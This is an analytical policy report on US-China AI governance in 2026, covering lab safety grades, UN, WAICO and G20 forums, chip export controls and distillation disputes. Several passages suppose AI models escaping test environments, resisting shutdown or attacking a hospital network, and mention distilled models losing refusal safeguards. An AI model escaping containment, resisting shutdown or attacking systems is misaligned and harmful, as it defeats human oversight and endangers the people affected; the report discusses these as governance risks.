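| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | F |
| xAI | F | D- | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F |

All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, which covers testing for dangerous capabilities. None had published a full safety framework, which sets out which abilities would be too dangerous to release and what the company would do if it found them. But Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did better than Meta and xAI on current harms. That fits the Chinese rules, which are strict about what a chatbot tells the public but contain little about what it could help an expert build.

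The grades probably make the Chinese companies look somewhat worse than they are. Several indicators reward companies for signing international codes or publishing whistleblower policies, and a company that tests its models privately gets little credit for it. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's questionnaire. Only one of the seven experts, Yi Zeng, works in China, and he also helped lead the World Internet Conference project.

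Other evidence nevertheless supports the main finding. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a study of outside checks on AI companies, reported in January that its authors knew of no independent testing of Chinese systems before release. Siddiqui and colleagues had found that Chinese companies knew about tests for dangerous capabilities but did not yet use them systematically. China has the expertise, since the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory already runs risk evaluations close to American and British ones, according to research cited in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). But the reviewers for the Future of Life Institute thought Chinese companies were waiting for government instructions, and described this as "complete passivity" towards the most advanced systems.

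Four American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, promised to pause development if a model came close to certain danger thresholds, but all four have since weakened or dropped that commitment. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers call this "moving the goalposts". Some companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Anthropic and OpenAI have said they would support slowing down or pausing if well-funded developers in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could check.

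That condition makes the official talks more important than either government has claimed. American companies are offering to show restraint only if there is an international agreement, and Washington is not seeking one.

The US government has also intervened in model releases, even though its testing scheme is voluntary. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it within days, using export-control powers and citing national security. The Future of Life Institute says similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. Both governments can therefore stop a release, but China's regulator does so routinely over content, under published rules, while the American intervention relied on powers designed for exports.

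### What would show real convergence

The two governments have shared a vocabulary since 2023, when both signed the Bletchley Declaration at the British AI safety summit. Wasil and Durgin's *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes its warning about "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control". Another joint sentence of this kind would add little. Better evidence would come from decisions that cost a government or its companies something:

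- **A Chinese company holds back a model's weights because of a dangerous-capability test.** Chinese developers have won users around the world by giving models away, so withholding one would be expensive. It would show that they take misuse by strangers as seriously as American officials say they do.
- **Both countries make the same kind of test compulsory.** China would have to extend its content checks to dangerous capabilities, and Congress would have to turn voluntary testing into law. Companies in each country could then no longer point to looser rules in the other.
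- **Testers in both countries get similar results from the same models.** CAISI and DeepSeek differed by six months over a single model. If American and Chinese laboratories ran an agreed test for resisting shutdown, first on an open model and later on their own, they would have to settle what "loss of control" means in practice.
- **Each government reports its own near misses.** A warning about an attack by criminals is easy to send, because it embarrasses nobody in government. A report that a domestic model escaped its test environment, sent before journalists found out, would show that officials fear the technology itself as well as each other. Few countries are ready for this even at home: the World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries it assessed had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

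## Who should make the rules: the United Nations, a new organisation or no one

If American and Chinese officials agree on what counts as a serious AI incident, they will have to decide who else may use the definition. Beijing would probably offer it to the UN, while Washington would probably want to keep it between the two governments, given Kratsios's warning about a drift towards global governance.

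An American negotiator might therefore turn down a useful standard because of where China could take it next. Chinese negotiators worry instead that if the two powers settle matters privately, other countries may conclude that China's talk of equality was insincere. Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026) quotes Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, saying in June that AI "is not the exclusive domain of major countries".

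Understandings between the United States and China have led to global rules before. In November 2014, President Barack Obama and Xi jointly announced national climate targets, which helped produce the Paris climate agreement a year later. Trump has withdrawn the United States from that agreement twice. No American official has said publicly that the AI talks are meant to replace global rules, but the administration has opposed most of the other forums where governments could write them.

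### Six decisions, 2024 to 2026

| Date | Decision | Led by | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | UN General Assembly resolution on safe AI for sustainable development | United States | Led | Supported |
| July 2024 | UN General Assembly resolution on AI capacity building | China | Supported | Led |
| February 2025 | Paris AI summit declaration | France and India | Refused to sign | Signed |
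| February 2026 | Appointment of the UN scientific panel on AI | UN Secretary-General | Voted against | Voted for |
| July 2026 | Agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization | China | Did not sign | Signed |
| September 2026 | G20 Carolina Principles | United States | Led | Endorsed |

China accepted all six decisions. The United States supported China's resolution under Biden, but under Trump it has accepted only the text it wrote. China gave up little by accepting them, because none of the six limits what a Chinese company may build.

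The General Assembly adopted both 2024 resolutions by consensus, with no country asking for a vote. Each government wrote its own priorities into its text. The American text tied safe AI to human rights, while the Chinese text linked AI to sustainable development and national sovereignty, as Arindrajit Basu points out in *China's Pivot on Global AI* (2026). The Chinese text also called for a "non-discriminatory" business environment, a phrase that Chinese diplomats can use against chip controls. General Assembly resolutions are only recommendations, and both of these left out military AI, so the two governments could support each other's text without giving anything up.

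That tolerance ended at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, three weeks after Trump took office. About sixty countries, including China, signed a declaration in favour of "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States refused to sign, and Vice President JD Vance warned against paralysing the technology with regulation. Britain also refused, but because its government thought the declaration was unclear about global governance and said too little about national security. China's signature is therefore poor evidence that it took the dangers of AI more seriously than the countries that refused to sign.

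In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up two bodies. One is a panel of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the scientific evidence on AI each year. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of all member states, first held in July 2026. Neither body can make rules, and neither covers military AI. In February 2026, 117 countries voted for the panel's members and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

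An agreed account of the science can make rules easier to demand later, as the UN's climate panel has shown. This may explain why the United States voted against a panel that only summarises research. Trump has compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change, and officials who accept that comparison would want to stop the process at the scientific stage.

### China's new organisation

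Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Georgia, signed at the end of that month (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026).

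China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026)). Three days later Guo told reporters that China was the first country to do so. He said the organisation had 38 founding members and was still being set up, Xinhua reported. Most of WAICO's members have so far signed the agreement but not ratified it.

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) gives the fullest outline of what the organisation will do. A Council of members takes the decisions and a Secretariat in Shanghai carries them out. The Council can create working groups and can admit any other country as an observer. WAICO has three main jobs:

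- help developing countries obtain and use AI, through training, joint research and policy exchanges;
- match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and encourage open-source projects;
- support the UN's work on AI.

None of these involves inspecting models or licensing companies. The mandate does cover technical standards, according to the foreign affairs magazine India's World, and standards can shape a market without being law. Little is known about how WAICO will fund itself, and the published summaries do not explain how its members will vote. Both matter in an organisation with one very large member. A unanimity rule would let Laos block China, but Laos may not want to if China pays most of the budget.

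The 37 countries that had signed by August have nearly half the world's land and people, according to a Chinese estimate that SESEC quotes. China alone accounts for more than a third of those people. Most of the other signatories are in Asia and Africa, but Russia, Belarus, Serbia and Georgia had also signed. India's World notes that no Western or strongly Western-aligned country had joined and says none is likely to. India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates had not signed either, which is more awkward for Beijing because all three belong with China to the BRICS group.

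WAICO is outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026), but Chinese officials say it supports the UN. UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave that claim some credibility by attending the launch. He called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

Critics such as Arindrajit Basu expect China to build agreement among WAICO's members and then bring them to the UN with a common position. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), published by CEIAS, a Slovak institute that studies Asia, Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argues that such a body can change what officials consider normal simply by training them and bringing them together. He fears that they will come to accept state control of information as ordinary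 AI policy. CEIAS researcher Veronika Blablová sees WAICO more modestly, as a "container" for aid projects that China already runs with individual countries.

Blablová's description fits the evidence better for now, because almost everything China has promised through WAICO is training, cooperation centres and weather warnings. Caster fears the combined effect of those activities over ten years, which nobody can test yet because WAICO has barely opened.

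### The American text at the G20

Washington's most successful move was to use the G20, a group of large economies, to oppose international rules on AI. It held the group's 2026 presidency and invited ministers to Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, reported that American officials would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Canada signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety. Rozen and Whittington reported for Reuters that the American aims largely matched those of the biggest AI companies, nearly all of which are American.

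G20 ministers approved the "Carolina Principles". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that every member, including China and Russia, had endorsed them, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). The principles are not binding. Trump was due to present them to the G20 leaders in Florida in December.

The G20's *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) does not mention AI by name. The published text also has no clause calling on countries to avoid new regulatory bodies for AI, although The Star, which carried a Bloomberg report, wrote that it did. Ministers agreed to apply existing rules "where appropriate", to aim new regulation at problems that existing law cannot handle, and to consider what a country loses by adopting a technology late. On international rules, they called on members to "preserve national sovereignty in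 the governance of emerging technologies", though members may still take part in talks with other countries.

Other governments seem to have diluted the American proposal. According to GDN Online, Kratsios's prepared remarks had countries agreeing to "reserve" new regulation for novel considerations, while the final text has them "focus" it there. This is weak evidence, because only one word differs and Kratsios may have been paraphrasing. The final text also omits the clause on new bodies, which is stronger evidence because that clause was the main American request.

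The Americans still changed the G20's direction. A year earlier, under South Africa's presidency, a G20 meeting had stressed the importance of "global AI governance" in which developing countries participate meaningfully, and had referred to China's 2024 resolution. The G20's *Innovation Ministerial Statement* (2026), issued with the Carolina Principles, acknowledges the group's earlier AI principles but does not mention the UN.

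China could sign because the principles invoke "sovereignty", which suits it too, and encourage capacity building, which China itself promotes. American officials use "sovereignty" to mean that no international body may regulate their companies. Chinese officials use it to mean that no foreign government may tell China how to run its internet or dictate which technology another country buys. Their agreement on the word is therefore little evidence that the two governments would agree on an actual rule.

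### What each forum can and cannot do

One argument for a universal body is that AI can harm people who had no say in how it was tested or released. A model that escapes a test in California or a set of weights released in Beijing can do damage in Nairobi. Guterres made this point in Shanghai when he said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". A universal body can also collect evidence that no two governments have between them, such as which attacks are hitting small banks or hospitals in a hundred countries.

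UN bodies also continue when governments change. The Geneva talks of 2024 lapsed for more than two years, but the UN's panel and Global Dialogue have gone ahead without American support.

The UN moves slowly. It took 28 months to get from its first resolution on AI to a first meeting, the opening session of the Global Dialogue. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice president for technology, wants governments to prepare together for attacks by rogue AI models, but she told Bloomberg that agreement is "not easy" among so many countries. Many of those governments have no laboratory that could test a frontier model, and the UN cannot make an American or Chinese company submit to inspection. The Dialogue also does not cover military AI, where a misunderstanding would be most dangerous.

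WAICO could move faster than the UN because its members broadly agree on what they want. An editorial in *Nature*, quoted by Briefly's *China is leading the world on AI governance*, argued in 2025 that a global body of this kind was in every country's interest and that governments should join. But China proposed the organisation, hosts it and would supply much of the technology its members adopt. When a member asks WAICO whether a Chinese model is safe enough for its tax office, China will have an interest in the answer. Western governments that stay away for this reason make the problem worse, because they leave fewer members able to argue with Beijing.

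Two countries can reach an agreement quickly. Trump and Xi went from reviving the talks to agreeing on an incident channel in about four months. Most of the world's leading AI developers are in the United States and China, so warnings between the two countries cover many of the accidents that matter. The two governments can also discuss nuclear weapons, as Biden and Xi did in Lima. But their agreements don't bind French or South Korean developers, and a third country whose power grid is under attack has no right to the information shared through the channel.

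Another option is to have no international rule-maker. Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued for this in Chapel Hill, telling reporters that governments should regulate "practical and actual harm" rather than hypothetical harm. A medical regulator knows more about hospital software than any new AI agency would, and countries will learn more by trying different approaches than by all following one. Leaving the rules to each country works well for a biased hiring tool, whose harm stays mostly in the country that allowed it, but badly for cyberattacks, which cross borders. In the same week as the Chapel Hill meeting, as Stan noted, the chair of the Financial Stability Board told G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability. The board is a multilateral body of financial regulators, the kind of body Washington does not want for AI.

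These strengths suggest using a bilateral channel for emergencies that will be over in hours and a universal body for slow work such as comparing evidence and training regulators. The Bennett School's *Moving Beyond Competition* (2026), a Cambridge policy paper that draws on 714 international policy documents, similarly recommends cooperating on specific subjects without waiting for agreement on broad principles. This approach would suit Washington, which dislikes grand frameworks, better than Beijing, which tends to want the principles first.

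### What third countries want

Most developing countries want AI they can afford and people who know how to use it, and they would rather not choose a side to get them. Ethiopia's ministry of innovation said the country joined WAICO because it is committed to AI, digital transformation and international technology cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). The ministry gave no opinion on the US-China rivalry. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, went further, saying in Shanghai that WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping the future of AI.

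Arindrajit Basu wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had not backed the institutions Beijing was proposing. The July signatures made that out of date, but his broader finding holds up. Many governments were willing to consider China's emphasis on public order while also valuing human rights safeguards, and they dealt with China, the European Union and the United States at once. Brazil and Indonesia, for example, joined WAICO in July and, according to Lutnick, backed the American principles in September.

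The best thing China offers other countries is free AI models. Moonshot launched one, Kimi K3, just before the Shanghai conference. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that Beijing's bid to lead on rules would win little support without models like it. Users have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models nearly a billion times. A ministry that adopts such a model can run it on its own computers and adapt it to a local language, and neither its developer nor Beijing can switch it off.

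The United States offers better models and a complete package. Basu quotes the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan as saying in New Delhi, "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack." The United States also trains people. Mbachu describes dozens of young people learning digital skills at an American-sponsored centre in Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso. Southeast Asia has become a particular target for both powers, according to CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026), and Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam are all in WAICO.

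Washington damaged its own offer in June 2026, when it temporarily barred foreigners from using Anthropic's most capable models. The ban applied to European allies as well as rivals. Blablová thinks such sudden changes make China look like the steadier partner. A government planning to run its health service on American AI would have to take the risk of such changes seriously. Washington has also withdrawn from the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which coordinates cybersecurity training for poorer countries, and cut the State Department staff who did this kind of diplomacy, according to Basu.

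China may not keep sharing its AI models freely, either. Chatham House, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Chinese agencies discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download the companies' models. Companies also cannot charge much for a model that anyone can copy, as Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, points out in the CEIAS discussion. If the companies stop giving models away, WAICO's members will have less reason to care what it recommends.

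Neither power's offer includes much protection against dangerous models. A country that receives a powerful model and a training course still needs someone to warn it if the model turns out to be dangerous. Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models had safeguards that were easier to get around than those of Western models, and she sees WAICO as a possible way to spread better testing.

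### Rivals or partners

The incident channel could be the clearest test of whether two-country talks and wider rules can support each other. Suppose an American model breaks into a hospital network in Brazil, and Washington warns Beijing. If the two governments have also agreed to tell the affected country, their channel provides part of what a global system would. If Brazil learns of the incident from the press instead, other governments will have good reason to think the channel serves only the US and China, and to put more effort into the UN or WAICO.

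What China does with any shared definition or test will matter as much. It could give the UN's scientific panel a neutral description of the method and let other countries decide whether to use it, or it could announce that Washington had accepted a Chinese-led standard. That announcement would confirm Kratsios's warning, and American officials would probably share less at the next meeting.

The G20 leaders' text in December will show whether Washington still wants an explicit promise not to create new bodies, and whether China would sign one so soon after founding WAICO. The administration could also send technical staff to the next Global Dialogue, or observe WAICO without joining it. Tsinghua CISS devoted part of a podcast in July to whether the United States and China could engage through WAICO. Observing would not commit the United States to anything, so a refusal would suggest that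 Washington objects to the organisation itself.

The two levels have already helped each other in one small way. Lutnick told Bloomberg that American and Chinese officials met during the G20 gathering in Chapel Hill and "really talked about how we could work together". He also said he saw no reason to ease chip restrictions.

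## Chips, export controls and copied models: whether they belong in AI talks

In Chapel Hill, Lutnick repeated what American officials had said before the 2024 Geneva talks, that the United States does not negotiate over its chip controls. Chinese officials keep objecting to the controls. Neither government is likely to give way, because each needs computing power for its main AI goal at home. Washington wants to keep its lead, and advanced chips are the part of AI that it can most easily withhold from a rival. Beijing wants AI in most of its factories and offices, and Chinese companies need chips to train models and run them for customers.

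American officials therefore treat the controls as security policy. Chinese officials see them as containment, so they will suspect that US requests for openness about AI dangers are meant to help the US stay ahead.

### What Chinese companies may buy

The Commerce Department has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has tightened the rules several times, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reports that Trump made an exception in late 2025 for Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not the company's best. In January 2026 the department began to consider H200 applications case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them.

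By 11 May 2026, two days before Trump arrived in Beijing, the department had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia H200s and similar chips from AMD to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. The figures come from a House Foreign Affairs Committee report, cited in *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026). Tencent got approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000 and Baidu for 43,000, although the Pentagon has identified all three as having ties to the Chinese military.

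Chinese companies seem to have made little use of their approvals to buy US chips. On 20 November Bessent said that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, but that there was "a paucity of orders". He thought China was trying to build its own chips and was "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chinese companies may also have ordered few H200s because they could rent better chips abroad.

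### What they may rent

A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could still use them over the internet in a data centre in, say, Malaysia. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to close this gap. It took effect three days later, on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The same applies to companies from other countries under a US arms embargo. "Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores

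1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

and the limit works out at roughly 760 H200s. Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips or more. The rule therefore leaves small customers alone but covers almost any serious attempt to train a leading model. Splitting the work between linked data centres does not help, because the limit applies to their combined total.

Suppliers also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk that someone will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The recommendation systems of online shops and social media are also exempt. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

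This second requirement conflicts with the American plan to sell AI to the world. A Brazilian or Indonesian data-centre company now needs a licence that an American competitor in the same city does not need. Brazil and Indonesia have both joined China's new AI organisation.

### Treasury against Commerce

The Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), normally writes its own rules. But when it announced a rule on remote access in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that he had never seen that happen.

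The two departments had been arguing over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms. American officials suspect it of passing Nvidia chips to China, while Megaspeed says it takes export law extremely seriously. On 13 November Bessent complained on television that the Treasury, State and Defense departments had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on an export control list, but that Commerce "has the pen" (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*). The day before, Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive.

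*Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that Trump had approved new curbs three times while Lutnick delayed them. *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) describes Bessent challenging Lutnick at a White House security meeting. Such leaks usually come from one side of a quarrel, but Bessent's public complaint confirms that there was a quarrel. A week later he played it down and said that everyone was following Trump's instructions.

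It was not entirely clear what those instructions were. In his complaint, Bessent said Trump wanted China to receive no Nvidia chips "above H100s", yet a week later he gave the H200 as the limit. The H200 has more and faster memory than the H100 but the same processing speed, so Bessent may have been speaking loosely.

Neither department proposed trading the controls for anything from China. But the administration approved almost 900,000 chips in spring and restricted rented ones in autumn, which makes it hard for Chinese officials to know what American security requires. The dispute also put Bessent in an odd position, because he presents the AI dialogue to the public and his department wrote the newest restriction.

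### Copied models

A developer with too few chips can save computing power by learning from someone else's model. In distillation, the developer sends a strong model many questions, records the answers and trains a cheaper model to give similar ones. The developer never sees the strong model's weights, but gains some of the benefit of the computing power used to train it. Companies routinely do this with their own models. American officials object when Chinese companies do it to American models without permission, because it weakens the chip controls.

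The United States made this accusation in April 2026, shortly before Trump went to Beijing, and again on 8 September, shortly before Xi came to Washington. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of "industrial-scale" distillation since late 2024 and listed the American models that each had targeted, according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026). Officials added that the Chinese government probably knew what the companies were doing, which is a weaker charge than saying that it had ordered the distillation.

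Much of the public evidence comes from American AI companies. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It later attributed campaigns to seven laboratories based in China, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). A company that runs a model is well placed to notice thousands of accounts asking similar questions, but it also competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders cannot inspect its logs. The disclosures are good evidence that copying happened. However, EconoTimes adds that they do not measure how much Chinese AI owes to distillation, so they only weakly support the idea that Chinese companies caught up mainly by copying.

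China's Ministry of Commerce called the September accusations groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson describes distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and says that some American companies have distilled Chinese models. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report that the ministry accused Washington of wanting a monopoly over computing power.

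Most of this defends the practice without denying that the six companies engaged in it. The comparison with American companies also omits that Chinese developers publish many of their models for anyone to download and adapt, while Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to use their models' answers to train competitors. The ministry's claim that the accusations lack a legal basis is stronger, because breaking a company's terms of service is not clearly theft.

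Distillation is mostly a commercial dispute that negotiators could leave to trade officials, but it also raises a safety concern. A copied model may acquire a skill such as finding software flaws without the original's refusal to help attack a hospital. The two governments could discuss how to test for this gap in safeguards without agreeing on who copied whom.

### China's own levers

China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals needed for strong magnets and many electronic parts. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them. It announced much wider controls that October, then suspended them for a year under a trade truce with Trump. In June 2026 China's commerce ministry issued a notice on how it would handle reports from the public about illegal exports of strategic minerals (MOFCOM, 2026).

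In July 2025, Trump let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, a weaker chip than the H200, and Lutnick said this was part of the deal on rare-earth magnets. Washington is therefore willing to bargain over chips when it urgently needs something in return, but it has not treated cooperation on AI safety as an urgent need.

China can also make US export approvals less valuable by discouraging its companies from buying the approved chips. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips had backdoors, and Beijing later hesitated over H200 imports to protect its own chipmakers.

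Beijing often answers American restrictions with its own. In June 2026, after the United States added Chinese firms to its list of "Chinese military companies", China's commerce ministry restricted exports to ten American entities and took measures against 46 US companies in government procurement (MOFCOM, 2026). In August it responded to American restrictions on Chinese equipment and imports by tightening controls on drone-related exports to the United States and retaliating against seven American companies. CISTEC, a Japanese centre for trade security, describes the August measures in *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026) ("China's series of counter-measures to steps by the US Federal Communications Commission and others").

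China's newest source of leverage is a draft list of export controls, published on 16 October 2026, which covers 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban some exports, including the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. It would also ban exports of some advanced chip designs, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Exporters would need a licence for other technologies.

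The draft leaves most of China's AI business abroad unaffected. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that foreigners could still use restricted models through websites and apps, and that the ministry would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licences for open-source exports. The ministry says the revision is routine and aimed at no particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). But Chinese officials had been discussing limits on foreign access to the country's best models since at least July, when the Trivium China Podcast noted that Washington was moving to restrict the same models from the US side.

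The ministry gave misuse as one reason for the controls, and mentioned AI that can write and modify malicious software on its own. American officials have similar fears about Chinese open-weight models. If Beijing used its licensing requirement to stop a company from releasing a model that was too good at hacking, its export controls would achieve part of what Washington wants from safety talks. Nothing suggests that the two governments have discussed using the controls this way.

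### The case for keeping chips out

The United States would take a risk by trading chips for Chinese promises to test models or report accidents. The chips would keep working for years, but the promises could lapse at any time, and Washington would find it hard to tell whether China was keeping them.

The trade would also weaken what officials see as their main protection. Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. More chips for Chinese developers would shorten that lead. Beijing would learn that it could demand concessions in return for cooperation that protects China as well, such as keeping weapons knowledge from terrorists.

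These are good reasons not to sell China the best chips, but they are difficult to reconcile with the H200 approvals. The administration agreed to let Chinese companies buy hundreds of thousands of powerful chips and announced no safety commitment in return. If those sales are safe enough to make for commercial reasons, it is hard to see why making them in exchange for a safety promise would be more dangerous.

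### The case for putting them on the table

China has fewer advanced chips than the United States, so an agreement to stop at today's level of AI would leave it permanently behind, and sharing detailed test results would show the United States how far behind it was. Beijing would be accepting both disadvantages while the United States continued to restrict its chip supply. On this view, Washington probably can't keep its chip controls and also get serious commitments from China.

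The two countries would also have to discuss chips if they ever wanted to slow AI development together. Each would need to check that the other was not secretly training a stronger model, and inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use more easily than they can track researchers' work. The remote-access rule already sets a limit on computing power and defines how to add it up across data centres. Negotiators could discuss how to count computing power without discussing whether to sell it.

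But there is little sign that selling chips to China would get Washington much in return, because China would presumably keep building its own regardless. The weak H200 orders suggest that it already values independence more than access to second-tier American chips. For a serious trade, Washington might have to offer Nvidia's best chips, which it has kept from China since the controls of October 2022.

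### What the governments agreed anyway

| Date | Chips, trade and copying | AI cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 – May 2026 | Trump allows H200 sales; US officials accuse Chinese companies of distillation | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to restart AI talks |
| June – August 2026 | China retaliates twice against American restrictions | Neither side withdraws from the planned talks |
| September 2026 | US agencies name six Chinese companies | The two governments agree to a dialogue and an incident channel |
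| October 2026 | China drafts export controls on AI | No public effect on the dialogue |
| November 2026 | The US restricts remote access to chips | Trump and Xi agree on human involvement in military decisions, according to Bessent |

China did not make any of these agreements conditional on relief from the controls. On 9 September its commerce ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington punished companies for distillation, but said in the same statement that China was willing to hold constructive discussions on AI. The ministry threatened countermeasures again over the November rule, which it said departed from what the two presidents had agreed (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*,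 2026). Neither ministry threatened to leave the AI dialogue, and Xi met Trump two days later.

That counts against the claim that China will not cooperate at all while the controls last. But it supports the American position less than it seems to, because American chip policy had loosened before the two presidents revived the talks in May. A supporter of linkage could therefore argue that the H200 decision helped to bring China back. The weak orders make that doubtful but do not rule it out, because Beijing may have welcomed the gesture more than the chips.

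The agreements also committed both countries to little. Neither promised to limit its models, publish its test results or admit inspectors, which are the commitments one would expect a country short of chips to refuse. The case for linkage has therefore failed for modest steps, but it has not yet been tested for large ones.

### What would settle it

The next few months will put more pressure on this separation. The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), and overseas data centres face their licence deadline about five weeks later. If China responded by cutting rare-earth exports but still sent its experts to the AI dialogue, the two subjects would look separable, at least in talks. They would look linked if it cancelled a meeting and gave chips as the reason.

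A request that required Beijing to give something up would better show how it views safety cooperation. Washington might ask it to stop a company from publishing a model that had scored worryingly high on a hacking test. If Chinese officials asked for evidence of the danger, they would be treating the request as a safety matter, whereas demanding chips in return would confirm that they expect concessions for cooperating.

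An accident could also bring the two subjects together, whether or not the governments wanted it. If a Chinese company's model escaped while running on rented Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre that lacked the required licence, a warning through the incident channel would also be evidence of an export violation. Chinese officials would have a strong reason to keep quiet unless Washington had promised in advance not to use such reports for enforcement.

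## What each side said it wanted and got in 2026

In their September 2026 announcements, the American and Chinese governments each gave the incident channel one sentence, and neither sentence mentions enforcement. They have published almost as little about the rest of their AI talks. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and their economic teams discussed AI in New York four days before the Washington summit.

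Both governments say they have set up a dialogue and a channel. They use different names for the dialogue but describe its purpose in the same words. An American official said on television that the two presidents had made a commitment on military decisions, the most ambitious commitment attributed to them.

### Beijing: a protocol or a dialogue

The White House published its account of the Beijing summit on 17 May, with a title about deals for American workers, farmers and industry. Officials spoke about AI separately. During the visit, Bessent told CNBC that the two countries were discussing a protocol to keep the most powerful AI models away from non-state groups. On 19 May, after Trump had gone home, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the presidents had agreed on a government dialogue on AI.

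A protocol would require specific steps from each government, such as making companies check who is using a powerful model, while a dialogue commits them only to talk. Neither government mentioned a protocol in what it said about AI in September. Bessent may have been describing a subject for later talks, or Beijing may have agreed to a dialogue but not a protocol.

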